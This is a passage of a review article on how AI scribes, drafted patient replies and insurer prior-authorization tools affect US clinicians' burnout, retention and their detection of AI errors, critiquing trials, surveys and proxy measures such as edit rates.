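# How AI deployment affects clinician retention, engagement and the checking of AI outputs

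## The jobs, the tools and what is measured

Clinicians in American hospitals, clinics and insurance companies increasingly start from something an AI system has produced. The software drafts visit notes or replies to patients' messages, suggests diagnoses, or sorts requests for coverage, and a nurse or doctor has to check the result before anyone acts on it. This raises the questions of whether the change relieves the staff or wears them out, whether they stay, and how many of the software's mistakes they catch. These questions belong together because the people who have to catch the mistakes are the same people who may burn out or leave.

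US hospitals have quickly adopted generative AI, which is software that composes new text. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) estimated from a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals that 77% used it, up from 32% a year earlier. Much of its appeal is the prospect of less paperwork. In *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*, a review of 73 sources, Sucharitrak (2026) cites figures showing that 45.2% of physicians had at least one symptom of burnout in 2023, down from a peak of 62.8% in 2021.

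### The people who check

Physicians usually carry the final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment. Advanced practice clinicians, mainly nurse practitioners and physician assistants, also see patients, diagnose and prescribe, with a degree of independence that varies by state. Nurses give most bedside care and, in many clinics, also answer patients' messages. All three groups already work with AI drafts. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 Stanford pilot of drafted replies whose users included physicians, advanced practice clinicians, nurses and pharmacists. Burnout research hardly covers nursing assistants and other support staff, as Sucharitrak points out, although work that AI removes from physicians may pass to them.

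Utilization reviewers are nurses and doctors who judge whether care is medically necessary and whether insurance will cover it. They review care before treatment (prior authorization), during it (concurrent review) or afterwards (retrospective review), as KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) terms these stages. Some reviewers work for insurers and others for the providers that bill them, and the two groups have different powers.

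An insurer's reviewer compares the request with the plan's coverage criteria, and the insurer may then refuse to pay. Hospitals employ their own reviewers, largely to prevent or contest such refusals. *Quality improvement project to reduce medicare 1-day write-offs* describes a routine in which a hospital's utilization review nurse checks whether a patient's stay meets Medicare's criteria for inpatient status and advises the treating team. Harder cases go to a physician advisor, a doctor who reviews charts for the hospital. If the insurer has denied inpatient care, the hospital can ask for a "peer-to-peer" conversation, in which the ordering physician explains the medical need to a physician representing the insurer (Fairchild, Duncan and colleagues, 2024, *Insurance denials*). At UW Medicine in Seattle, physician advisors also hold these conversations, and a team of three reviewed hundreds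 of denials in its first six months.

Hospital-side reviewers can also find against an admission, though. ABQAURP's *Physician Advisor Roles*, from a certifying board for review physicians, lists written opinions that "support or refute" the need for admission. Under a rule from CMS (2020), the federal agency that runs Medicare, a hospital must have a review committee with at least two doctors, none of whom may review a patient they helped to treat. The committee can find an admission or a continued stay unnecessary. A hospital reviewer's mistake can therefore also deprive a patient of care, even if the usual incentive is to support the admission or stay.

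### Four uses of AI

An ambient AI scribe records a visit, with consent, and turns the recording into a formatted draft note for the clinician to review, edit and sign. This definition comes from *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* (Merlino, Blue and colleagues, 2026), which describes a rollout to more than 4,000 clinicians at the Cleveland Clinic. Scribes are the most common AI tool in Richwine and colleagues' survey, at 73% of hospitals. Researchers have begun to test scribes' effect on burnout in randomized trials.

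Tools that draft replies to patient messages rank second among the writing tools here, at 42%. The software reads a message a patient sends through the hospital's secure website and proposes an answer. Clinicians often ignore the draft. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in a large New York health system used 19.4% of the drafts, and that the system wrote drafts for every message, including the 80% that received no reply.

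With diagnostic and treatment suggestions, the clinician accepts or rejects a marked region on a scan or a recommended drug, and may have no text to edit. In the same hospital survey, 55% used AI to help interpret medical images, 54% for clinical decision support and 41% to recommend treatments. The typical risk with these suggestions is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output when other available information shows that it is wrong.

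Other software sorts coverage requests or predicts how they should be decided. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) covers a survey of 93 health insurers by state insurance regulators. Of the 76 companies that sell individual plans, 52 use or are exploring AI to approve prior authorization requests, and 9 use or are exploring it to deny them. Other tools forecast how much care patients will need. For example, naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, used an algorithm to predict how long patients would stay in rehabilitation, which the company called only a guide, according to AHCJ, an association of health journalists. On the provider side, 30% of hospitals use AI to write prior authorization requests.

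Few insurers report AI denials, but AI may also influence denials that a human reviewer signs. The reviewer may have read a file that AI summarized, and Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, worry that such summaries could steer the reviewer toward a particular answer. An AI scribe's note goes into the patient's record, which supports the bill, so an insurer's reviewer may be reading one AI system's summary of another's note. The wording of the record can also affect how much the insurer pays. The Daily Record's *Insurers and hospitals turn to new AI for age-old battle* (2026) cites a Blue Cross Blue Shield analysis that linked roughly $663 million in inpatient spending to more aggressive, AI-enabled coding by hospitals, though Blue Cross Blue Shield has a financial interest in the estimate because it pays the bills.

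### Leaving, and meaning to leave

Turnover is the share of staff who leave an organization in a given period, counted from employment records. Turnover intention is a person's own estimate, given in a survey, of how likely they are to leave. Researchers often use intention because they can survey staff in weeks instead of tracking departures for years, but the two measures can give very different results.

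Hamidi, Bohman and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating institutional physician turnover attributable to self-reported burnout and associated financial burden*, measured both intention to leave and actual departure in the same physicians. They surveyed 472 Stanford physicians in 2013, and a third party checked the medical staff roster two years later. In 2013, 28% said they intended to leave within two years; by 2015, 13% had left. Physicians who intended to leave were more likely to do so (24.8%, against 7.8% of the rest), but of the 59 leavers whose intention was on record, 26 had not expected to leave.

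Burnout was more strongly associated with intending to leave than with leaving. Among physicians with symptoms of burnout, 58.7% intended to leave, compared with 18% of the others, a difference of about 41 percentage points. In the same two groups, 21% and 10% actually left, a difference of 11 points. The difference in intention was therefore about 3.7 times the difference in departures. These figures come from one academic medical center, and Hamidi and colleagues ask for data from other kinds of organization. Still, the figures suggest that a study of AI that measures only intention to leave could overstate the benefit for retention several times over.

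Much of the evidence so far on AI scribes and retention is of this softer kind. Merlino and colleagues report that 60.0% of users at the Cleveland Clinic agreed that the scribe had made them more likely to remain in practice. This is a stated likelihood, and it concerns remaining in practice rather than staying with one employer. Some of the paper's authors work for the vendor.

### Burnout and engagement

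Burnout is a work-related state of exhaustion, cynicism and a reduced sense of accomplishment. The standard questionnaire, the Maslach Burnout Inventory, has 22 items, but busy health systems often prefer a shorter one.

Only one of the Mini-Z's ten items measures burnout. Respondents use their own definition of the word and pick one of five answers, which *Trends in Insomnia, Burnout, and Functional Impairment among Health Care Providers* lists in full. The answers run from enjoying the work with no symptoms to feeling completely burned out and perhaps needing help, and anyone who picks the third or worse counts as burned out. Researchers have validated the question against the emotional exhaustion part of the Maslach inventory, according to *Trends in Clinician Burnout With Associated Mitigating and Aggravating Factors*, so we learn rather little about cynicism from it. Because of the cut-off,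 the published percentage changes when a doctor improves from the third answer to the second, but not when one improves from the fifth to the third, which may be a larger gain.

The Stanford Professional Fulfillment Index uses more questions. According to *Association of Burnout, Professional Fulfillment, and Self-care Practices of Physician Leaders*, four items on work exhaustion and six on interpersonal disengagement give a burnout score from 0 to 40, and another six on fulfillment give a score from 0 to 24. A change in either score should not be compared directly with a change in the Mini-Z percentage, because they are different quantities.

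Engagement means energy, dedication and absorption in one's work. A nurse can be free of burnout and still be bored, so low burnout does not establish engagement. In much burnout research, the closest measure of engagement is the Oldenburg Burnout Inventory. *Assessing the Impact of a Shinrin-Yoku (Forest Bathing) Intervention*, a trial with health professionals, describes the inventory's 16 items as running from exhaustion to vigor and from disengagement to dedication. These items cover energy and dedication but leave out absorption, which is arguably the part most relevant to careful reading. How often clinicians use a tool does not measure engagement, because people can rely heavily on software in work that no longer interests them.

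### Quality of checking

The measure that matters for patients is the detection rate, the share of wrong AI outputs that the human reviewer notices and corrects. Calculating it requires knowing which outputs were wrong. Researchers can plant errors or have independent experts recheck the outputs. Both methods are laborious, so hospitals and vendors tend to use figures that the software already records.

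One of these is the edit rate, the share of drafts that clinicians change before sending. A 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues shows that it can be badly misleading. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, according to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates. Judging by the edit rate, more than half of the erroneous drafts had received attention. Yet 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal properly with the errors, a detection rate of 25% to 35%, so some had edited a draft and left the mistake in it. The physicians' own impressions were no more reliable, as 75% found the drafts safe.

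Editing time is a similarly flawed measure of checking, because it includes time spent shortening the text. AI drafts tend to be long, and Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes physicians having to remove unnecessary detail as well as errors. A doctor can spend two minutes trimming a wordy reply and miss a wrong dose, or correct the dose in five seconds. Edit distance, which counts how much the text changed, has the same flaw. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found it in common use.

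Agreement with the AI may be the worst of the substitute measures. In a 2024 study, researchers at Mass General Brigham judged 7% of AI-drafted replies unsafe to send unedited. Newer models may do better, but if an AI is wrong in 7% of cases, a reviewer who accepts everything agrees with it 100% of the time, while one who catches every error and never overrules a correct output agrees 93% of the time. Useless and perfect checking therefore differ by only seven percentage points, and a rise in agreement could mean either that the AI has improved or that the reviewer has stopped checking.

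Insurers face the same difficulty with decision speed and approval or denial rates, which Mello and colleagues consider too basic for monitoring AI. Successful appeals are only a partial measure of errors. In one study of Medicare Advantage, the private version of Medicare, nearly 82% of appeals overturned the denial, but patients appeal only a small fraction of denials, so this figure doesn't give the overall error rate.

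### Errors that get through

A simple formula connects the software's reliability with the reviewer's:

**errors that get through = number of outputs × AI error rate × (1 − detection rate)**

If a clinic handles 1,000 AI-drafted replies in a month and the AI's error rate is 7%, 70 drafts are wrong. If staff catch 30% of those, they correct 21 and send 49 with errors. If they catch 60%, they send 28 with errors. Now suppose they are catching 60% when the vendor halves the error rate to 3.5%, which leaves 35 wrong drafts. If staff then check less carefully because they see fewer mistakes, and catch only 20%, they correct 7 and still send 28. Had they kept catching 60%, they would have sent only 14.

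The formula's count of outputs should include only those that somebody relies on, since a draft that a clinician discards cannot mislead a patient. The detection rate is an average, so reviewers who correct misspelled names but miss drug interactions can still score well. The formula also treats all errors alike and leaves out the mistakes that reviewers introduce when they overrule a correct output.

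### What has to be true

These measures could be linked. If AI takes over the typing, clinicians may become less exhausted and fewer may leave, and the experienced, engaged staff who remain may catch more errors. Each step is a hypothesis that could be false even if the others are true.

AI may both relieve and threaten staff. Sucharitrak argues that AI tends to shift effort from writing to overseeing, and offers this as a framework for others to test. Some clinicians also fear for their skills or their jobs.

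Reducing burnout might then have little effect on retention. Suppose a tool moved ten of every hundred physicians out of burnout, and burnout caused the whole 11-point difference in departures at Stanford, which Hamidi and colleagues do not claim to have shown. About one more physician per hundred would stay over two years, too small a change for a single clinic to distinguish from chance. People also leave for other reasons. In a national survey that Sucharitrak cites, emergency nurses named burnout less often than better pay elsewhere and insufficient staffing.

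The last step, that clinicians who stay or are engaged will check AI outputs better, is the least obvious. A nurse with ten years on a ward can recognize a wrong dose, but she may also have had longer to get used to a tool that is usually right. A clinician who is grateful for the help may also read the tool's drafts less suspiciously. Researchers who measure burnout in a trial of AI scribes can't tell whether checking has changed unless they also count the errors in the notes that clinicians sign.

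## AI note-taking and clinician burnout: the trials

Ambient scribes are the only AI application in Sucharitrak's review whose strongest evidence on burnout comes from randomized trials. Two of those trials compared clinicians with and without a scribe, and both found a modest fall in exhaustion. Surveys without a control group report seemingly much larger falls in burnout. But when researchers measured working time across five health systems, scribes saved only about 15 minutes per eight hours of scheduled patient care.

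### How a scribe could reduce burnout

Physicians spend about 2.3 hours on documentation for every 8 hours of patient care, according to a figure cited in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026). An AI scribe produces a draft note by the time the patient leaves, so the doctor types less during or after the visit. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (Olson, Meeker and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the clinician can highlight a passage of the draft to see the transcript or hear the recording behind it.

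If correcting an AI draft is quicker than writing the note, doctors can finish more notes between patients and take fewer home. That could reduce burnout, particularly exhaustion. *Electronic health records and burnout* (Adler-Milstein, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) linked time spent in the electronic record after hours with exhaustion, but not cynicism, among primary care clinicians.

Unfinished notes also burden memory, because a doctor who writes up a morning visit in the evening has to remember its details all day. In *Cumulated time to chart closure*, Shah, De Arrigunaga and colleagues (2024) found that burnout was associated with the total time clinicians take to close their charts. A scribe may ease this burden even if it saves few minutes. Duggan, Gervase and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology*, describe a pilot in which clinicians closed more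 of their visits on the same day once they had a scribe.

A doctor who isn't typing can look at the patient. Olson and colleagues consider this kind of attention central to professional satisfaction and think it offers some protection against burnout.

Any of these steps can fail. A draft may need so many corrections that it saves no time, and one user in Duggan and colleagues' pilot called the tool "far less time-saving than I had anticipated". A hospital may fill the saved time with more patients. Checking a draft is also work, of a different kind from writing one. The benefit also depends on what the AI scribe replaces. Before they had one, 83% of Olson and colleagues' participants typed their notes, 47% dictated at least some of them, and 16% had a human scribe.

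### Randomized trials

Clinicians who volunteer for new software may differ from those who don't, and their burnout may change for reasons unrelated to the software. Randomized trials address both problems by giving the software to a random subset of volunteers and comparing them with the rest, who are similar on average.

Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians at UCLA to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use its rival Nabla, or work as usual for two months from November 2024. They balanced the groups on note-writing time, burnout score and clinic days per week. The primary outcome was the change in note-writing time, and all well-being measures were secondary.

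The table gives each product's effect relative to the control group, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. These intervals show the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. If an interval includes zero, the difference is not statistically significant.

| Outcome | DAX Copilot | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Time writing notes (primary) | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) |
| Mini-Z total, 10–50, higher is better | +2.83 (+1.28 to +4.37) | +2.69 (+1.14 to +4.23) |
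| Task load, 0–400, lower is better | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) |
| Work exhaustion, 0–4, lower is better | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) |

Only Nabla significantly reduced the primary outcome. DAX Copilot's effects on task load and exhaustion were significant, while Nabla's narrowly missed significance. The trial's preprint, *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, also pooled the two products and found that exhaustion fell by 0.27 points (0.07 to 0.48).

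That is about 7% of the scale, so the improvement is small. The Mini-Z total is also a weak measure of burnout itself, since nearly all its items concern other things, such as stress and the work environment. But physicians used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, so the trial measured the effect of having access to a scribe. Physicians who use one for most visits may benefit more. Lukac and colleagues want larger trials at several centers to confirm the findings on well-being.

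Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* describes a 24-week "stepped-wedge" trial by Afshar and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin, with 66 practitioners in two states and well-being as the main question. In this design, everyone eventually gets the tool, but researchers randomly assign staggered start dates, so those still waiting serve as the comparison.

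The trial had two co-primary outcomes, both from the Stanford Professional Fulfillment Index. A combined measure of work exhaustion and interpersonal disengagement fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale (0.25 to 0.62). Professional fulfillment rose by 0.14 points (0.004 to 0.28). The researchers did not count this increase as significant, although the interval just excludes zero and *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, gives a P value of .04. They probably set a stricter threshold for each outcome, as researchers usually do when they test two primary outcomes.

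Among the secondary outcomes, time spent on notes fell by 0.36 hours a day (0.17 to 0.55), or about 22 minutes. Work outside working hours fell by half an hour a day (0.09 to 0.90 hours), but this result was no longer significant when the researchers removed the top 3% of daily observations, so it depended on a small number of very long days.

The third trial, at Duke, was narrower and compared two scribes with each other. In *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026), 160 outpatient clinicians were to try both in turn, half starting with product A and half with product B. The researchers compared burnout, which is the outcome in the trial's title, along with satisfaction with workflow and several measures of efficiency. They analyzed surveys from 136 clinicians.

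Users of Product B rated their satisfaction 0.60 points higher on a seven-point scale (0.32 to 0.90) and spent 3.19 fewer minutes a day in notes (1.50 to 4.87). The two products did not differ meaningfully in their effect on burnout. They also did not differ on "pajama time" (work in the record during evenings and days off), which hardly changed. Personal and work-related burnout fell from the start of the trial with both products, but no group worked without a scribe, so we can't tell how much burnout would have fallen anyway. Sucharitrak counts the Duke result as randomized evidence that scribes reduce burnout, but on that question the trial is only a before-and-after study.

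### Surveys before and after

The most striking figures come from surveys of the same clinicians before and after they received a scribe. Olson and colleagues gathered such surveys from six US health systems. The share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days, a drop of 13.1 percentage points (6.5 to 19.7). The share with severe burnout, defined by a stricter cut-off, fell from 18.4% to 12.2%.

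*Ambient Documentation Technology in Clinician Experience of Documentation Burden and Burnout* (You, Dbouk and colleagues, 2025) covers two more health systems. At Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts, burnout fell from 52.6% to 30.7% after 84 days. Neither the rise in professional fulfillment, from 29.7% to 34.9%, nor the change in intention to leave was significant. Emory Healthcare in Atlanta asked clinicians how the process of documentation affected their well-being, but didn't measure burnout. The number who called the effect positive rose from 1 to 20 out of 62.

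Such surveys are hard to interpret partly because of who takes part. Emory began with a few clinicians in each specialty and invited the rest only after these early users had judged the tool helpful. Sutter Health in California chose 100 clinicians for its pilot, including clinical leaders and medical informatics champions, as Stults, Deng and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluation of an Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation Platform for Clinicians*. These clinicians may benefit more from an AI scribe than colleagues who never asked for one. Others may sign up when their workload is at its worst, and would then have felt better a month later even without the scribe.

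Many participants also never answered the second survey. In the six systems, 272 of 451 clinicians completed both surveys, and because one system left out the burnout question, the main result rests on only 186 people. At Mass General Brigham, 192 of 873 completed both the first survey and the one at 84 days, and at Emory, 62 of 557 completed both. Those who gave up on the scribe may have been less likely to reply. If the people who dropped out had started at the same level of burnout as the rest and had not changed, the average fall would shrink from 13 points to about 8 in the six systems, and from 22 points to about 5 at Mass General Brigham. This assumption is pessimistic, but the surveys can't rule it out. Mass General Brigham's *Ambient Documentation Technologies Reduce Physician Burnout and Restore 'Joy' in Medicine* acknowledges that the results probably reflect the system's more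 enthusiastic users.

Without a control group, researchers also can't separate the scribe's effect from whatever else changed. A general decline in burnout is unlikely to explain a 13-point fall in 30 days, because even the national fall from the 2021 peak averaged less than one point a month. A quieter season or a new hire in a particular clinic could have had a larger effect.

The way the survey was conducted may also have affected the results. For five of the six systems in Olson and colleagues' study, the survey came from Abridge, the company that makes the scribe. Respondents were not anonymous, and the researchers acknowledge that some may have wanted to please the leaders who had brought in the tool. In the second survey, the questions on mental effort, attention and after-hours work began with "With Abridge", which encourages respondents to credit the product. Abridge did not pay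 the researchers who analyzed the data, but at least one author was affiliated with the company.

*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) found no significant change in burnout among clinicians in Hawaii who used Abridge for three months. Of the 80 who took part, 79 finished and answered every survey. Burnout fell from 59.5% to 50.6%, or from 47 people to 40, which could easily be chance (P = .34). The clinicians did find writing notes much less mentally demanding, with their average rating falling from 12.3 to 6.6 on a scale from 0 to 20.

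The Hawaii study and the six-system study found nearly the same average improvement on the burnout question, so their results do not contradict each other. In Hawaii, the average answer improved by 0.2 points, from 2.8 to 2.6 on the five-answer scale. In the six systems, it improved by 0.47 points on a scale that Olson and colleagues had stretched to ten, which is about 0.2 points on the original scale. Olson and colleagues had more than twice as many people in their burnout analysis, and they used a one-sided test, which makes it easier for an improvement to count as significant.

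### How much time scribes save

Rotenstein and colleagues' study, published in JAMA in April 2026, is much larger and uses data from the record system instead of clinicians' impressions. It covers 8,581 clinicians at five academic health systems, of whom 1,809 received a scribe between June 2023 and August 2025. The researchers compared the change in adopters' working time with the change among colleagues without a scribe over the same months, and adjusted for lasting differences between individuals. This method, known as difference-in-differences, removes trends that affect both groups equally. It can't correct for every difference between adopters and their colleagues, and at four of the five systems clinicians had chosen to adopt the scribe.

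For every eight hours of scheduled patient care, adopters spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the record (9.1 to 17.7), a 3% reduction, and 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation (13.7 to 18.3), a 10% reduction. They also saw 0.49 more patients a week (0.17 to 0.81). Their record work outside scheduled hours fell by 3.1 minutes, but this change was not significant (from a fall of 6.8 to a rise of 0.5).

Before the adopters had a scribe, they spent 7.4 hours in the health record for every eight hours scheduled with patients, including about 3.5 hours outside scheduled hours. A saving of 13 minutes is a small fraction of that time.

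Some groups gained more than others. Primary care clinicians spent 25 fewer minutes in the record. Advanced practice clinicians saved 39 minutes, about 20 of them outside scheduled hours, while attending physicians' after-hours work did not change. Clinicians who used the scribe for at least half of their visits saved 27 minutes of documentation and saw one more patient a week. Some alternative analyses did find a significant fall in after-hours work across all adopters, so a small benefit is possible. The estimates are most robust for the first five months. After that, clinicians might save more time as they get used to the software, or less if hospitals add visits.

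### Why burnout might fall more than working time

Rebecca Mishuris of Mass General Brigham was a senior author of both the hospital system's burnout survey and the JAMA study. When the survey came out in August 2025, she said physicians told the hospital they "have their nights and weekends back". When the JAMA study appeared, she said in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that the time savings were "unlikely to fully account for changes in burnout". The JAMA study did not measure burnout, so it could not test what else might explain those changes.

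Part of the gap comes from the way researchers count burnout. A small change in scores can greatly change the percentage of clinicians counted as burned out, because many score close to the cut-off. Mass General Brigham counted anyone who scored above 1.33 on a scale from 0 to 4 as burned out, which included just over half of its respondents at the start. If their scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, a figure chosen here only for illustration, and everyone's score fell by 0.44 points, the average effect in the Wisconsin trial, the burned-out share would drop from 53% to 31%, almost exactly the change Mass General Brigham reported. A fall of 22 percentage points can therefore come from a small drop in scores, which makes it less surprising that the time saved was modest.

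The two kinds of study also cover different people. Rotenstein and colleagues counted everyone who received access to a scribe, including those who never opened it. Only about 32% of these adopters were known to use it for at least half of their visits, though usage was unknown for a quarter of them. In Mass General Brigham's survey, 48% of those who responded after 42 days said they used it that often, so the respondents had probably saved more time than the average adopter. But even heavy users in the JAMA study saved only about 21 minutes of total record time, which seems too little to explain a large change in burnout.

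Relief from mental effort could account for some of the rest. In the UCLA trial, DAX Copilot users saved no significant amount of time, yet their exhaustion and task load fell at least as much as those of Nabla users, who did save time. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the DAX Copilot group was simply more enthusiastic. The result fits the idea that a scribe helps by recording the visit so that the clinician doesn't have to remember it. Harvey and colleagues propose something similar, calling the scribe a "mental offloading tool". The size of this relief is uncertain, though. In Hawaii, mental demand fell by 28% of the scale, while in the UCLA trial task load fell by 8% to 10% of its scale relative to the control group. The questions differed, but the Hawaii study may well have exaggerated the effect because it had no control group.

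Fewer evenings spent on notes is a weaker explanation for lower burnout than clinicians' own reports suggest. In Hawaii, the number who said they spent at least eight hours a week on notes outside the clinic fell from 25 to 6. But in the record system's data, which covered only the heavier users, "pajama time" (after-hours work in the record) fell by just 3.6 minutes a day, and the change was not significant. The clinicians may have misjudged their hours, or the work may have felt shorter because it was easier. Some may also have finished their notes earlier and then spent the evening on something else in the record. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians may use saved time for messages, test results or checking documentation for accuracy, and may value this even if they don't go home sooner.

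More attention to the patient is another possible explanation, but clinicians and patients disagree about whether it improved. Olson and colleagues' participants rated their ability to give patients undivided attention at 8.6 out of 10 with the scribe, up from 6.5. Clinicians in Hawaii also felt more attentive, but the share of heavy users' patients who said the clinician had definitely listened carefully rose only from 92.6% to 93.2%. With scores already that high, the patients' survey had little room to show an improvement. A doctor may also enjoy a conversation more without the patient noticing, and burnout depends on the doctor's experience.

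Expectation is the hardest explanation to exclude, even in the randomized trials, because physicians know whether they have a scribe. Those who received one may have rated their exhaustion lower because they expected to feel better, and the UCLA control group may have felt worse for missing out. Expectation could also explain why DAX Copilot users improved without saving time. Researchers could test this by giving one group a scribe and another an extra fifteen minutes a day of protected time for notes. Both groups would then have something to look forward to, so if the scribe group still ended up less exhausted, neither extra time nor novelty could easily explain the difference.

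## Whether AI keeps clinicians in their jobs or drives them out

Several health systems claim that AI scribes keep clinicians from leaving, which would make sense if scribes make the work less exhausting. But no published study appears to compare how many users and non-users actually left. The claims rest either on what clinicians say about their plans or on falls in turnover that may have had other causes. The evidence that AI drives clinicians out is no better, since it comes mainly from surveys of clinicians' anxiety and intentions.

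Employers care about retention because replacing a clinician is expensive. They have to recruit a successor, lose revenue in the meantime, and wait for the newcomer to become fully productive. *Analysis of Electronic Health Record Use and Clinical Productivity* (Melnick, Fong and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate of up to $1 million for each physician who leaves, and *Clinician Turnover Crisis* (Pennic, 2025) gives a figure of $52,350 for each nurse. An AI scribe that prevented even a few departures could therefore pay for itself.

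### Claims that scribes improve retention

At the Cleveland Clinic, 60.0% of users agreed that the scribe had made them more likely to remain in practice. Merlino and colleagues, some of whom work for the vendor, Ambience Healthcare, mention this figure in passing in a paper about how the health system rolled out the software. They don't give the question's wording, the number of people who answered or the response rate, and they had no comparison group.

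Even a careful survey of this kind would be hard to interpret, because a doctor who never considered leaving can still agree that a helpful tool makes staying more likely. In Hamidi and colleagues' Stanford study, 72% of physicians did not intend to leave within two years. If the Cleveland Clinic's staff are similar, people who already planned to stay could account for the entire 60%.

MedCity News nevertheless reported the figure as a finding about retention, under the headline *Ambient Scribes Improve Clinician Retention, Cleveland Clinic Research Shows*. Eric Boose, who co-wrote the paper, told the outlet that several clinicians planned to delay retirement or keep working full time because of the scribe. This is better evidence than general agreement, since these clinicians seem to have been considering a change. But several is few among more than 4,800 users, and their plans can change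 again.

John Muir Health in California uses the same vendor's scribe. Becker's Hospital Review's *John Muir Health projects $3M savings with AI’s help* quotes John Muir's chief medical information officer, Priti Patel, on an estimated $3 million saved through lower physician turnover. She said the health system was still verifying the data. Turnover was significantly lower in 2024 than in earlier years. Patel acknowledged that many factors had contributed, but physicians' feedback suggested that the scribe was one of them.

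At $1 million per physician, $3 million is the cost of only three departures, and a medical group can easily lose three fewer doctors than the year before by chance. If John Muir assumed a lower replacement cost, the estimate would represent more departures, but the article gives neither that cost nor the turnover rates.

The Permanente Medical Group, also in California, makes a similar claim. Kristine Lee, one of its leaders, said that physicians' voluntary turnover had fallen from an all-time high to pre-pandemic levels, but she gave no rates (Feldheim, 2026, *Beyond the buzz*). Turnover would probably have fallen from an all-time high without any new software. SullivanCotter's *The Science of Staying* (2026), a national survey of more than 1,000 clinicians, describes a general slowdown in turnover since the pandemic, so employers without scribes may have seen much the same improvement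 as John Muir and Permanente.

Pennic's article covers a report by KLAS, a research company that surveys clinicians about their record systems. KLAS identified 288 clinicians who planned to leave when first surveyed but later said they planned to stay. Of these, 73% cited improvements to the record system, a category that includes ambient scribes and many other changes. But the group includes only clinicians who changed their minds in this direction. Without knowing how many went from planning to stay to planning to leave, we can't tell whether retention improved.

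"Retention" can also refer to continued use of an AI tool rather than staying in a job. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, a study of an emergency department network, reports a 90-day retention rate of about 91%, which is the share of clinicians who kept using the scribe. Harvey and colleagues do mean staff retention when they predict that wider use of scribes will improve it.

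### Why nobody has settled the question

Hospitals know which clinicians have an AI scribe and which have resigned, so they could compare resignation rates with and without one. Rotenstein and colleagues had data on more than 8,500 clinicians, some with a scribe and some without, but did not include departures as an outcome.

Simply comparing turnover among physicians who use an AI scribe and those who don't would be misleading, because a physician who has already accepted a job elsewhere has little reason to learn new software. Departing physicians would therefore tend to be non-users even if the scribe had no effect on anyone's decision to leave.

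Timing creates another bias. Suppose a hospital introduces a scribe in April and counts departures over the whole calendar year. Everyone who left before April counts as a non-user, because clinicians had to stay until then to use the scribe. The scribe would appear to prevent departures that happened before it was introduced. Researchers can avoid this by counting departures from the same date in both groups. They should also compare clinicians by whether they were offered the scribe, ideally at random, rather than by whether they chose to use it.

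### From less burnout to fewer departures

Without direct evidence, the argument that AI scribes keep clinicians in their jobs is an inference from two claims, that scribes reduce burnout and that burnout makes people leave. Randomized trials provide some support for the first claim, although *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis, rates the certainty of the evidence as limited.

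The higher departure rate among burned-out physicians at Stanford gives some support to the claim that burnout leads physicians to leave. But a badly run department could cause both burnout and resignations, and an AI scribe would not fix the department. Even if burnout caused the whole difference in departure rates, the 13-point fall in burnout that Olson and colleagues reported would mean only about 0.7 fewer departures per hundred physicians a year.

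An effect of this size could still be worth having. It would save about $7,000 a year for each physician with a scribe if a departure costs $1 million, or about $1,750 if it costs $250,000. By comparison, Rotenstein and colleagues estimate that scribes add $167 a month in visit revenue per clinician, or about $2,000 a year. Retention could therefore be one of the largest financial benefits of a scribe or a fairly minor one, and hospitals don't have the data to tell which.

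Studies of electronic record use cast doubt on whether less time on paperwork will keep clinicians in their jobs. Melnick and colleagues followed 314 physicians in a New England network of outpatient practices from March 2018 to February 2020, before AI scribes were common. Of these, 32 left, or 5.1% a year. The researchers expected those who left to have spent more time in the record, particularly on messages, because earlier studies had linked such work to burnout.

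They found instead that clinicians who left had spent less time on their inbox than those who stayed, about 0.5 hours versus 0.7 for every eight hours of scheduled patient care. After adjustment for age, gender, specialty and workload, less time on messages and less total time in the health record were each associated with a higher chance of leaving. Time spent writing notes, the task that scribes take over, had no clear relationship with leaving (odds ratio 0.99, 95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.05, where 1 means no relationship).

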